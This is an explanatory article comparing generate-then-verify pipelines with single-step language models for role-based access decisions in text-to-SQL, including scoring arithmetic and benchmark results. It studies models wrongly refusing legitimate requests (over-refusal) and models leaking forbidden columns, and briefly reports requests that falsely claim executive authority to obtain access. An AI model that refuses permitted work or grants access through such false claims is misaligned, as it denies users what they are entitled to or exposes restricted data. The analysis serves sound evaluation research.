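# Generate-then-verify pipelines for access decisions by language models: refusal precision and the cost in legitimate access

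## Access decisions by language models and how they are scored

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what with which resource. When a user, or a program working for the user, makes a request, some component makes an access decision by comparing the request with a policy on what that user may have, then granting or refusing it. In a conventional database, this is a lookup in a list of permissions, and the same request from the same user gets the same answer every time.

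Organisations now use large language models to give people access to data, which complicates access decisions. An employee types a question in plain English, and a model fetches the answer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model generates its output from learned patterns, so a reworded question can get a different answer, and that it has no built-in way to identify the user. Each request must still be checked against the access policy.

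One design for access decisions is the generate-then-verify pipeline. A first model, the generator, writes a database query or proposes an action, and a second model, the verifier, judges whether that output may run. In a single-step design, one model both decides on access and produces the answer. A third design uses fixed rules instead of a language model to decide on access. Defenders of these designs disagree mainly about how often each one lets forbidden requests through and how often it blocks legitimate ones, so it matters how people count those two errors.

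### One clerk, one question

Suppose a company keeps a table called employee with columns for name, department and salary. A clerk may read names and departments but not salaries. The clerk asks, "What is the average salary?"

The company would probably not write this rule for the clerk personally. Under role-based access control (RBAC), permissions attach to roles, and a user may do whatever the user's role allows. The permissions come in different sizes. A table permission opens a whole table, while a column permission opens only certain columns of it. The reference page for PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, the command that hands out permissions in a widely used open-source database, has a form for each. The clerk's role needs the column form:

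```
GRANT SELECT (name, department) ON employee TO clerk;
```

The clerk does not write database queries, so a text-to-SQL system, which turns a question into a query in the database language SQL, does it instead:

```
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM employee;
```

To decide on access, one checks the tables and columns the query uses against the role's grants. This query uses the employee table and its salary column. The role has no permission on salary, so the correct decision is to refuse. Klisura and colleagues give nearly the same case, with salaries averaged by department, as an example of a single-step model returning a query it should have withheld.

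A query needs permission for every column it reads, including those it doesn't display. "List the employees who earn more than 50,000" returns only names, but the database has to read salaries to answer it. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, therefore determine the required permissions from the columns in a query's joins, groupings, sort orders and filters as well as those it displays. They define a permission as a triple of table, column and operation, so a role may be allowed to read a column but not to overwrite it.

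A study needs a correct decision for every request before it can score a model, and studies define that decision differently. Klisura and colleagues define a request as permissible if some query can answer it using only tables and columns open to the role. Fei and colleagues use one reference query, written by an expert, and label the request "deny" if the role lacks any permission that query needs. If the role can't run the reference query but could get the answer with a different, permitted query, the request is permissible under the first definition and denied under the second.

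Averages are a harder case. A rule that forbids the salary column also forbids AVG(salary), but many organisations would let a clerk see the average as long as no individual's pay is revealed. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives AVG(salary) as an example of a safe alternative to individual salaries, and counts returning it as a success. The same SQL is therefore a violation in one study and a good answer in another. The verifier cannot settle this, so the policy has to state whether the role may see aggregates. In what follows, the clerk's policy does not allow them, so the question is forbidden. Column rules also miss salaries that can be inferred from other columns. Someone with access to hourly wages and hours worked can multiply them to get the salary, and Fei and colleagues explicitly leave this kind of inference out of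 their benchmark.

### Scoring a thousand requests

Once each request has a fixed correct answer, every decision falls into one of four cells. Refusal is the "positive" class here, as in a medical test, because it is what the system is supposed to detect. In an invented set of 1,000 requests, the policy forbids 400 and allows 600.

| | System refuses | System permits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids (400) | 360 correct refusals (true positives) | 40 false permits (false negatives) |
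| Policy allows (600) | 90 false denials (false positives) | 510 correct permits (true negatives) |

A false permit, also called leakage or a violation, is a forbidden request that the system allows. A false denial, which many authors call over-refusal, is a legitimate request that the system refuses. A "false positive" can be either error, depending on whether a study treats "allow" or "deny" as its positive class.

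These four numbers are enough to calculate every score except execution accuracy, which also depends on whether the permitted queries worked. Suppose 408 of the 510 correctly permitted requests led to a query that ran and returned the right result.

| Score | Meaning | On the invented set |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden share (s) | fraction of all requests that the policy forbids | 400 / 1,000 = 0.40 |
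| Refusal precision (P) | share of refusals that were right | 360 / 450 = 0.80 |
| Refusal recall (R) | share of forbidden requests that the system refused | 360 / 400 = 0.90 |
| Refusal F1 | harmonic mean of P and R, 2PR / (P + R) | 0.85 |
| False-permit rate | share of forbidden requests that the system permitted, 1 − R | 40 / 400 = 0.10 |
| False-denial rate | share of legitimate requests that the system refused | 90 / 600 = 0.15 |
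| Execution accuracy | share of generated queries that run and return the correct result | 408 / 510 = 0.80 |

The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two inputs than an ordinary average is, so a system that does badly on one of them cannot get a high F1 by doing very well on the other.

Denominators need watching. In the table above, each error rate has its own: false permits over forbidden requests, false denials over legitimate ones. Fei and colleagues divide both errors by all requests, which would turn the 10% false-permit rate into a violation rate of 4%, and the 15% false-denial rate into an over-refusal rate of 9%. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* also takes leakage over all queries. Nothing is wrong with this, but 4% in one paper and 10% in another may describe identical behaviour. To get back to the rates used here,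 one divides the violation rate by s and the over-refusal rate by 1 − s. (The violation rate of Fei and colleagues includes one further error, which the invented set leaves out: the request was legitimate, but the query that the model wrote for it strayed into a forbidden column.)

Execution accuracy has the same problem. Klisura and colleagues describe it as the correctness of queries that the system has rightly permitted, which on the invented set is 408 out of 510, or 80%. Fei and colleagues report Safe-EX, the share of all legitimate requests, including those wrongly refused, that get a correct and compliant result. On the same set, that is 408 out of 600, or 68%. False denials account for the entire 12-point gap, because Safe-EX counts them as failures and the first score excludes them.

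### What precision, recall and F1 leave out

The false-denial rate is the share of legitimate requests that a system refuses, so it measures how much legitimate work the system blocks. Studies often report refusal precision, recall and F1 instead. High precision alone does not show that a system blocks few legitimate users, because precision is the share of refusals that are correct. The total number of legitimate requests, which is needed to calculate the false-denial rate, is not used to calculate any of these three metrics.

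The invented set has 450 refusals, 360 right and 90 wrong, and 40 false permits. If these counts stay fixed and only the number of legitimate requests changes, precision remains 0.80, recall 0.90 and F1 0.85. With 3,600 legitimate requests instead of 600, the 90 false denials are 2.5% of legitimate use. With 100, they are 90%, and the system is close to useless. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) shows that, for classifiers in general, the number of true negatives can change arbitrarily without changing the F-measure. In access control, the true negatives are the legitimate requests that the system permits, and permitting them is most of what it is for.

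The missing number can be recovered if the study gives the forbidden share. Let there be N requests in total.

1. The policy forbids sN of them, and the system refuses a fraction R of those. Correct refusals therefore number RsN.
2. Precision is correct refusals divided by all refusals, so for each correct refusal there are (1 − P)/P wrong ones. False denials number RsN × (1 − P)/P.
3. Legitimate requests number (1 − s)N. Dividing the false denials by this figure removes N:

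**false-denial rate = (s / (1 − s)) × R × (1 − P) / P**

On the invented set this is (0.4/0.6) × 0.9 × (0.2/0.8) = 0.15, as expected. The same result follows from the standard expression for precision in terms of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, which *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) uses to express F1. In this setting, prevalence is the forbidden share, sensitivity is refusal recall, and one minus specificity is the false-denial rate.

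A system's precision can also change while its behaviour stays the same, which causes trouble when people apply a benchmark's precision figure to an office. If the system still refuses 90% of forbidden requests and 15% of legitimate ones, but only 100 requests in 1,000 are forbidden, it makes 90 correct refusals and 135 wrong ones. Its precision falls from 0.80 to 0.40. *Evaluation* (2020), a general work on such measures, treats prevalence, here the forbidden share, as a property of the population that the experimenter does not control. That is only partly true of access-control benchmarks, because their builders write the roles, and the roles determine the forbidden share. The three sets by Fei and colleagues, which add roles to the existing text-to-SQL benchmarks Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, have forbidden shares of 47%, 65% and 76%. Their automatic screening flagged any set of roles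 that denied 5% of requests or fewer, or 90% or more. The forbidden share in real offices may well be lower than in all three sets, since people mostly ask for things their jobs entitle them to, but this is a guess.

The forbidden share matters for another reason: it sets the score of a system that does nothing but refuse. Such a system catches every forbidden request, so R = 1. Its refusals are right exactly as often as requests are forbidden, so P = s. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

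**F1 from refusing everything = 2s / (1 + s)**

which is 0.67 when half the requests are forbidden. The next table sets this baseline beside the false-denial rate that the formula above gives for a system with the P and R of the invented example, whose F1 is 0.85 in every row.

| Forbidden share | False-denial rate at P = 0.80, R = 0.90 | F1 from refusing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5% | 0.18 |
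| 0.40 | 15% | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 22.5% | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.89 |

In the last row, a system that refuses every request gets a better F1 than the system under test. An F1 of 0.85 is respectable when few requests in the test set are forbidden but poor when most are, so readers cannot judge a study's F1 unless it also reports the share of forbidden requests.

Taking "allow" as the positive class does not solve this problem, because a model can then gain points by allowing nearly everything. Fei and colleagues take this approach in AC-F1, which credits compliant answers to legitimate requests and penalizes violations and over-refusals. The invented set of a thousand decisions would score 0.89 on AC-F1, compared with 0.85 on refusal F1. Llama3-SQLCoder-8B, one of the models they tested, refused essentially no requests on the Spider set, forbidden or legitimate, yet scored 66.3 out of 100. It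 behaved the same way on BIRD, where a larger share of requests is forbidden, and scored 50.5.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which deals with language models as judges of other models' output, criticizes F1 because it depends on prevalence and on which class one treats as positive. For access decisions, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of forbidden requests refused and the share of legitimate requests permitted. The invented system would score (0.90 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875, while always refusing and always permitting would each score 0.5, whatever the share of forbidden requests. However, Klisura and colleagues report one version of F1 and Fei and colleagues another, so comparing their systems on legitimate access takes some arithmetic.

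### Where the second model sits

These scores apply to any system that grants and refuses requests, whether it contains one model or several. Pipelines with a verifier can be arranged in three ways, depending on which requests the verifier judges.

- **The verifier alone decides.** The generator writes a query for every request without seeing the policy, and the verifier makes the only access decision, as in the pipeline that Klisura and colleagues tested.
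- **The verifier re-examines permits.** The first model applies the policy itself, and the verifier sees only the requests which that model has permitted, with the power to refuse them after all.
- **The verifier re-examines denials.** The first model again applies the policy, but here its permits stand, and the verifier sees only its refusals and may overturn them.

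## The case for a second model that checks the first

Supporters of the generate-then-verify pipeline argue that writing a query and deciding whether someone may run it are different jobs, and that models do better when each does only one. They add that conventional software often works this way, with one component producing an action and another validating it before it runs.

Klisura and colleagues argue for a second model that checks the first, and they test the idea. They gave language models the same kind of database questions in a single-step design and in a pipeline, then compared the refusals. The study appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and was published at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in March 2026. Both versions report the same figures for the data, the refusal scores and the test of written reasoning. The published version adds a table on agents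 that retry failed queries and a paragraph on which queries benefit most from a verifier.

### Databases with four roles each

Spider and BIRD are collections of databases that come with English questions and a reference query for each question. Neither records who is asking. Klisura and colleagues converted the databases from SQLite, which has no user permissions, to PostgreSQL, which does, and gave each database four roles:

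- Role 1 can read everything, like a senior analyst.
- Role 2 can read only some of the tables, like the staff of one department.
- Role 3 can open every table but read only some of the columns.
- Role 4 can read a few non-sensitive tables and some aggregated attributes, like a new or external worker.

The visible tables and columns were sampled at random, with the condition that the role could still combine the tables open to it. A closed column therefore doesn't necessarily sound sensitive, so a model has to read the policy and can't do well by guessing that salaries are private and office addresses are not. This probably makes the test harder in one respect than access decisions in a real office, where column names often suggest which data is restricted.

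The Spider version has 153 databases, 612 roles and about 19,600 queries. The BIRD version has 80 databases, 320 roles and about 35,800 queries, and its databases and policies are larger.

A deterministic policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules without a language model, set the correct decision for each request. If a role can open the students table but not its email column, the engine labels a question about student emails "deny". The paper's formal definition allows for any compliant query, but the paper describes the engine as re-evaluating each pair of question and reference query, so the labels probably depend on the columns in that reference query.

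The authors chose text-to-SQL as their testbed because a program can compute the right answer, which allows exact scoring.

### From question to verdict

In the single-step design, one model receives the database schema (the list of tables and columns), the question, the user's identity and the access policy. It replies with either a query or a fixed refusal phrase. The pipeline splits this up:

1. The generator receives the schema and the question, but neither the policy nor the user's identity. Its prompt asks for a single SQL query and nothing else.
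2. The verifier receives that query, the user's identity and the policy, which is a list of GRANT statements. Its prompt contains neither the original question nor the schema.
3. The verifier explains what the query does, lists the tables and columns it uses, and decides whether the user may run it.
4. It ends with "Final Decision: ALLOWED" or "Final Decision: DENIED".
5. If the verdict is ALLOWED, the query goes ahead. In every other case, the user gets the refusal phrase.

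Because of the last step, a garbled or unfinished verdict leads to a refusal. This default is safer, but it turns some of the verifier's formatting mistakes into false denials.

Keeping the verdict separate from the query also removes one kind of leak. Klisura and colleagues found that when one reply had to contain both, smaller models such as Mistral 7B sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote all or part of the query anyway. In the pipeline, the system takes only the verdict from the verifier's reply and ignores any SQL in it.

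The two models do different jobs, and only the verifier decides whether to allow access. If it wrongly writes ALLOWED, no other part of the pipeline can catch the mistake.

### The salary example

The paper illustrates the difference with a small company database. The employee table has columns for an ID, a name, a department ID and a salary. The department table has an ID, a name and a location. User_3 may read every column in both tables except salary and location.

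User_3 asks for the average salary by department. To answer, a query has to match employees to departments and then average the salaries in each group. With the table names spelled out in full, the generator's query is:

```
SELECT department.name, AVG(employee.salary)
FROM employee
JOIN department
  ON employee.department_id = department.dept_id
GROUP BY department.name;
```

The query reads four columns:

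| Column | Use in the query | Open to User_3? |
|---|---|---|
| department.name | displayed and used for grouping | yes |
| employee.salary | averaged | **no** |
| employee.department_id | matches employees to departments | yes |
| department.dept_id | matches employees to departments | yes |

The verifier detects that the query reads salary, which User_3 may not see, and denies it. The single-step model had the same policy in its prompt and wrote the same query, a correct SQL translation of the question, but returned it to the user without applying the policy.

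Three of the four columns here are open to User_3, so the query is partly compliant. According to Klisura and colleagues, a verifier helps most with such queries, which include those that combine an open table with a closed one, average a closed column, or touch one closed column in an otherwise open table. Single-step models already handled clearly permitted and clearly forbidden requests reliably. This fits the argument for checking, since a hasty reader would miss something in a partly compliant query. For Spider and BIRD, however, the evidence that a verifier helps most with these queries is a qualitative review of errors, and the paper gives no scores by query type.

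### Refusal scores in the two designs

The study used four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. DeepSeek trained the last, a 14-billion-parameter model, to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table gives refusal F1 for zero-shot prompts, which contain instructions but no worked examples. The gains are differences between F1 scores.

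| Model | Spider, single-step | Spider, pipeline | Gain | BIRD, single-step | BIRD, pipeline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.080 | 0.701 | 0.852 | 0.151 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.051 | 0.757 | 0.851 | 0.094 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.158 | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.206 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.275 | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.264 |

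The pipeline scores higher in all eight comparisons. For three of the four models, the gain is larger on BIRD, where the policies are longer and a single model has more to keep track of.

The paper does not state what share of its test sets is forbidden, but about half of its fine-tuning data was. If the same is true of the test sets, refusing everything would give an F1 of about 0.67. In the single-step design, Mistral 7B scores below that on both datasets, and LLaMA 3.1 does so on BIRD. All eight pipeline scores are well above it.

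The model named in each pipeline row is the generator. GPT-4o-mini seems to have been the verifier throughout, because a table caption names it for BIRD and separate runs tested the other three models as verifiers. This would explain why the pipeline scores on Spider all lie between 0.871 and 0.883, while the single-step scores range from 0.599 to 0.832. In the Mistral row, then, the gain of 0.275 comes from replacing Mistral's access decisions with GPT-4o-mini's. The GPT-4o-mini row is the only one where the same model makes the access decision with and without the pipeline, so its gains of 0.080 on Spider and 0.151 on BIRD are the fairest estimates of what separating generation from verification adds by itself.

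Klisura and colleagues' claim that the pipeline "consistently outperforms" the single-step design holds for zero-shot prompts but not for few-shot prompts, which include worked examples. With examples, GPT-4o-mini scored lower in the pipeline than alone, at 0.775 against 0.832 on Spider and 0.720 against 0.780 on BIRD. But examples can be left out where they lower scores. When each design uses its best prompt, the pipeline still does better for every model on both datasets, though GPT-4o-mini's lead shrinks to 0.045 on Spider and 0.072 on BIRD.

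### The effect of written reasoning

The verifier is prompted to work through the query before giving a verdict. Language models often do better on multi-step problems when they write out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting), so part of the gain might come from the written reasoning. Klisura and colleagues reran the best-scoring GPT-4o-mini set-up of each design on Spider without it.

| Set-up | F1 with reasoning | F1 without reasoning | Loss |
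|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, few-shot | 0.832 | 0.743 | 0.089 |
| Pipeline, zero-shot | 0.877 | 0.798 | 0.079 |

Both designs lose about the same amount. The paper reports that, without reasoning, the models struggled more with borderline and partly compliant queries and caught fewer forbidden requests.

The pipeline leads the single-step prompt by 0.045 with reasoning and by 0.055 without it, so its advantage does not depend on giving the verifier more room to reason. This is good evidence for separating generation from verification, but the comparison is uneven because only the single-step prompt included examples. Those examples had raised GPT-4o-mini's single-step score from 0.797 to 0.832, so the pipeline's lead might have been larger without them. A zero-shot single-step run without reasoning would settle this, but the paper does not include one.

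The verifier's written reasoning also matters. Without it, the pipeline scores 0.798, practically the same as the ordinary zero-shot single-step result of 0.797. An organisation that added a second model but told it to answer only ALLOWED or DENIED, perhaps to save time, could lose most of the benefit.

This makes it important to know how much reasoning the single-step models did in the main comparison, but the paper is unclear on this point. It includes two versions of the single-step prompt. One tells the model to reason briefly about the tables and columns it needs, then output only the query or the refusal. The other forbids explanations. The verifier's prompt, which also appears twice, calls for reasoning both times. A table caption describes the single-step runs as using chain-of-thought, which suggests that they used the first version. Even that version leaves the model little room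 to reason, since its output is supposed to contain only the answer.

The DeepSeek model, which is trained to reason at length before answering regardless of the prompt, had the best single-step scores of the four models and gained the least from the pipeline. This may be because some of the other models' gains came from reasoning they had not done in a single step, but DeepSeek could also be the best of the four at this task.

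### The argument from division of labour

The reasoning behind the pipeline has three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A verifier should make fewer mistakes than a single-step model because its task is narrower. The single-step model must work out what the question means, find the relevant tables and columns, compare them with the policy, write valid SQL and follow the required format. The verifier only has to read a query and compare it with a list.

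If this is right, single-step models should let through more forbidden requests as the queries get harder to write. Fei and colleagues report what looks like this pattern on their version of BIRD, where GPT-5 committed violations on 9.4% of simple requests and 13.3% of the most difficult ones. They suggest that models under a heavier load prioritize writing SQL over following access rules. Violations also increased as queries combined more tables.

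But these percentages are shares of all requests, and harder queries read more columns, so the policy forbids more of them. The forbidden share at each level of difficulty can be estimated from Llama3-SQLCoder-8B, which refused nothing, so that its violation rate is roughly the forbidden share. It was 61% for simple requests and 81% for the most difficult. Dividing by these figures gives approximate false-permit rates:

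| Single-step model | Simple requests | Most difficult requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 15% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coding variant | 72% | 86% |

Difficulty makes almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the apparent rise came from the larger number of forbidden requests. The DeepSeek variant, which is much worse at refusing, does get worse as the queries get harder. So the premise may well hold for weaker models, including the small ones that Klisura and colleagues tested, but these two stronger models show little sign of it.

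**A concrete query is easier to check than a question.** The question "Who are our best-paid people?" names no columns, and someone has to realise that it involves salary. A finished query names the columns it uses. Klisura and colleagues define compliance accordingly. For a query *y* and a user *u*, let tab(*y*) be the tables the query uses and col(*y*, *t*) the columns it uses from table *t*. Let T_u be the tables open to the user, and C_u(*t*) the open columns of table *t*. The query complies if

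**tab(y) ⊆ T_u, and col(y, t) ⊆ C_u(t) for every table t in tab(y).**

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", so the check only compares lists. This premise is the most convincing of the three because it follows from what a query is and does not depend on any particular model.

The verifier judges only one query, so the system can refuse a request that a different, compliant query might have answered. Suppose the clerk's employee table also had an ID column that the clerk may not read, and the clerk asked how many people work in each department. A generator might count IDs when counting rows would give the same number. The verifier would be right to reject that query, but the system would have refused a legitimate request. The pipeline in the study has no step for sending a rejected query back and requesting another.

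**Leaving the policy out of the generator's prompt should improve its queries.** Long policies add thousands of characters to a prompt and don't help translate a question into SQL. Execution accuracy was indeed higher in the pipeline for every model on both datasets. But this choice also directly causes the gap described above, because a generator without the policy has no reason to look for a query that avoids a closed column.

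The experiment tests these premises only in combination. The pipeline differs from the single-step design in its prompt, its task and, for three of the four models, the model that makes the decision. The higher F1 scores show that the combination worked with these models on these data, but not how much each premise contributed.

### What the authors conclude

Klisura and colleagues conclude that explicit verification "improves refusal precision and lowers false permits". These two effects concern different parts of F1 and need to be examined separately. The researchers also fine-tuned models on access decisions and credit those models with a better balance between safety and usefulness. They recommend a hybrid, in which models learn to respect permissions and an independent check backs them up whenever sensitive data are involved.

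The published version also answers the objection that a database can enforce permissions itself, so the language model doesn't need to consider them. It simulates two agents on 2,000 requests, each allowed up to three retries. One agent writes and runs queries without considering permissions, and repairs them when they fail. The other checks the policy before writing anything.

| | Ignores permissions | Checks permissions first |
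|---|---|---|
| Calls to a language model | 5,168 | 2,734 |
| Wasted calls | 3,168 | 734 |
| Average time per request | 4.36 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

This is a reasonable argument for considering permissions early, even where the database makes the final decision. It is a weaker argument for generate-then-verify, because the successful agent checked permissions before generating. A pipeline that writes a query for every request before checking it makes two model calls for each forbidden request, one to write the query and one to refuse it.

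The paper lists several limits. Its policies are complete and unambiguous, whereas real access rules often have gaps, overlaps and conflicts. Roles never change, and nobody delegates permissions temporarily. The models receive the user's identity and the policy in the prompt, but a deployed system might have to infer them. Finally, a SQL query names the columns it reads, while a summary or a report can disclose restricted information without naming its source. The last limit bears on the second premise, because a verifier for free text would have nothing as concrete as a query to check.

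The evidence is also limited by the models tested, which date from 2023 to early 2025 and include only one that isn't small. Fei and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini and newer models in a single-step design, but they used different roles and labels, so their results can't be compared with the F1 scores above. On their Spider set, GPT-4o-mini committed violations on 17.0% of all requests and wrongly refused 10.4%, while GPT-5 committed violations on 2.6% and wrongly refused 2.0%. On BIRD, violations fell from 29.7% to 10.5%. A verifier behind GPT-5 would therefore have far fewer mistakes to correct than one behind GPT-4o-mini, especially on Spider. A newer verifier would presumably make fewer mistakes too, so we can't tell from these figures whether the pipeline has kept its lead.

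## The case for one model that applies the policy itself

In a generate-then-verify pipeline, the verifier compensates for a generator that ignores who is asking. If one model could reliably apply the policy while working on the question, a verifier would have little to correct. Because a single model receives the question and the policy together, it can also look for a permitted query when the obvious one needs a column the user can't access. It also needs only one call per request.

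An organisation can get such a model by training a small one on examples of permitted and refused requests, or by giving a more capable model the policy in its prompt. In the results published so far, the more capable models have done better.

### Training a model on roles

Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3.1 8B, the two models with the lowest single-step scores in their zero-shot test. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the tuned model uses

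**W + (α/r) × BA**

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only A and B. Klisura and colleagues chose r = 16 and α = 32. At that rank, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs about 131,000 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Each training example contained a database schema, a question, a user and the user's permissions. The correct reply was the SQL query in about half the examples and a fixed refusal phrase in the rest. Training made three passes over the data.

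The training data drew on every part of Spider, including its original test questions. For the evaluation, the researchers held back a set that shared no questions or database-role pairs with the training data. The same database could still appear in both sets under different roles, so the tuned models may have already seen its tables in training. No training data came from BIRD.

The last column below applies the formula for the false-denial rate, again assuming that the policy forbids half of the test requests.

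| Tuned model | Test data | Refusal precision | Refusal recall | Refusal F1 | Estimated false-denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Spider | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.933 | 6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Spider | 0.839 | 0.922 | 0.878 | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | BIRD | 0.562 | 0.807 | 0.663 | 63% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | BIRD | 0.566 | 0.754 | 0.646 | 58% |

On Spider, a small model learned to do the whole job well in one step. Training raised Mistral's F1 from 0.599 to 0.933, higher than any pipeline in the study, and the trained LLaMA roughly matched the pipeline.

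On BIRD, both tuned models scored far below the pipeline, which reached at least 0.816 with every generator. Tuned LLaMA scored 0.646, almost the same as the 0.647 it got without tuning when its prompt included a few examples. Both scores are below the 0.67 for refusing everything. Most of the shortfall was in precision. The tuned models still refused at least three quarters of the forbidden requests, but they also refused a great many legitimate ones.

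Long policies made this worse. Klisura and colleagues sorted the BIRD policies by length and found that the tuned Mistral's F1 fell from 0.77 on short policies to 0.55 on long ones, while its false-permit rate rose from 8% to 40%. (The precision and recall they report for long policies give an F1 of 0.46, not 0.55.) Truncation may be part of the cause. Training cut off inputs at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and the long policies, which averaged 22,700 characters, probably exceeded that limit. If the same limit applied in testing, the model did not receive the whole policy.

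### Training the permissions into the model

The prompt in that experiment still contained the policy, so an administrator could change a permission by editing text. Other researchers train the permissions into the model. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) describes two invented organisations with 20 roles each. One has a chief executive over 19 subordinates, while the other also has department managers, who inherit the permissions of their teams. The model had to learn who may ask for what from training sets of 6,000 examples, each showing a request, the requester's role and whether the model should grant the request.

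The researchers trained the same language models in two ways. One version only replied True or False, while the other answered or refused the request, as in a single-step design. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on two kinds of data, one adapted from Dolly, an existing collection of instructions, and one written by a language model.

| Data | Accuracy, decision only | Accuracy, decision and answer | False permits, decision and answer | False denials, decision and answer |
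|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Dolly | 88.8% | 79.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| Written by a model | 88.3% | 85.3% | 30.0% | 5.5% |

The model, like the other five language models in the study, made better access decisions when it didn't also have to answer. This is evidence for dividing the work, although the study was of trained single models. ModernBERT Large, a small text classifier that doesn't write answers, had the highest accuracy, 90.0%. However, conditioning the answers on roles did not make them worse. Another language model graded their correctness at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for models trained without roles.

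Almheiri and colleagues also tried requests that began with a false claim, such as that the user was authorised as chief executive. A model that replied only True or False resisted 70% of these attempts, and 87% after the researchers added similar tricks to its training. They did not study how to add or change roles after training. An organisation that restructured a department might therefore have to train the model again, whereas a model that reads its policy from the prompt needs only new policy text.

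Permissioned LLMs, which Jayaraman and colleagues proposed in 2025, control access at a coarser level. According to Almheiri and colleagues, the method divides data into domains whose records all require the same credentials, and adapts the model to them with LoRA and similar techniques. Klisura and colleagues object that this can separate finance from healthcare but not roles within a finance department.

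Two newer proposals also keep the decision inside one model. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains the model to reason through the user's permissions before it answers. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) needs no training. It steers the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, towards responses that the user's permissions allow.

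### Capable models without training

Fei and colleagues provide the best evidence that a capable model can apply a policy from its prompt. Their benchmark pairs different roles with 3,160 questions about 53 databases, which gives 21,502 instances.

A language model created the roles by inferring what sort of organisation would use each database and then proposing jobs with suitable permissions. Four experts in databases and access control reviewed each database's set of roles, and at least three had to approve it. They accepted 28 of the 53 sets at the first attempt and 16 after the model had revised them once, and rewrote the other nine themselves. The researchers then added two or three "DataOperator" roles per database, which can read most but not all columns. These roles account for over 40% of the instances.

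Every model received the same instructions without worked examples. In each run, the researchers paired every question with one randomly chosen role, and they averaged the results of five runs. Each output falls into one of six categories:

| Category | Access decision and outcome |
|---|---|
| Correct | the request is legitimate, and a compliant query returns the right result |
| Wrong | the request is legitimate, and a compliant query returns the wrong result |
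| Over-refusal | the request is legitimate, but the model refuses |
| Proper refusal | the request is forbidden, and the model refuses |
| Violation correct | the request is forbidden or the query breaks the policy, and the query returns the right result |
| Violation wrong | the request is forbidden or the query breaks the policy, and the query returns the wrong result |

Separating the two kinds of violation shows whether a model interpreted the database correctly but failed to apply the policy, or got both wrong, but the violation rate counts them together. The next table lists the violation rate first and the over-refusal rate second, both as percentages of all requests.

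| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 10.4 | 29.7 / 5.1 | 25.4 / 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning ("Coder") | 33.6 / 0.6 | 49.9 / 0.1 | 45.2 / 2.8 |

On Spider, GPT-5 let through about 6% of forbidden requests and refused about 4% of legitimate ones (calculated from its error counts). On BIRD, it let through about 16% of forbidden requests but refused only 2% of legitimate ones.

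These results come from different roles and labels than the pipeline scores, but both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, which allows a rough comparison. Its rates on Fei and colleagues' data convert to a refusal F1 of about 0.69 on Spider and 0.67 on BIRD. Its single-step scores in the other study were 0.797 and 0.701, so Fei and colleagues' test is probably not the easier one. On that test, GPT-5 reaches about 0.95 on Spider and 0.91 on BIRD, while GPT-4o-mini's pipeline reached 0.877 and 0.852 in the other study. No one has tested the two side by side, but GPT-5 alone seems likely to make better access decisions than GPT-4o-mini with a verifier.

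The two DeepSeek variants suggest that reasoning accounts for much of the improvement. On Spider, the reasoning variant committed violations on 2.1% of requests and the non-reasoning variant on 33.6%. Without access rules, they answered 78.8% and 77.0% of questions correctly, so the large gap is in access decisions rather than in the ability to write SQL. Klisura and colleagues also found that written reasoning improved refusals in both of their designs. Letting a single model reason before it replies may therefore provide some of what a verifier adds.

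The kind of reasoning matters, though. Snowflake trained Arctic-R1-7B to reason about SQL, yet it still committed violations on 48.7% of Spider requests, nearly the same as its base model's 49.7%. Fei and colleagues found that its reasoning often reached the correct decision to refuse, but the model then wrote a query anyway. A verifier that could block the query could catch this mistake.

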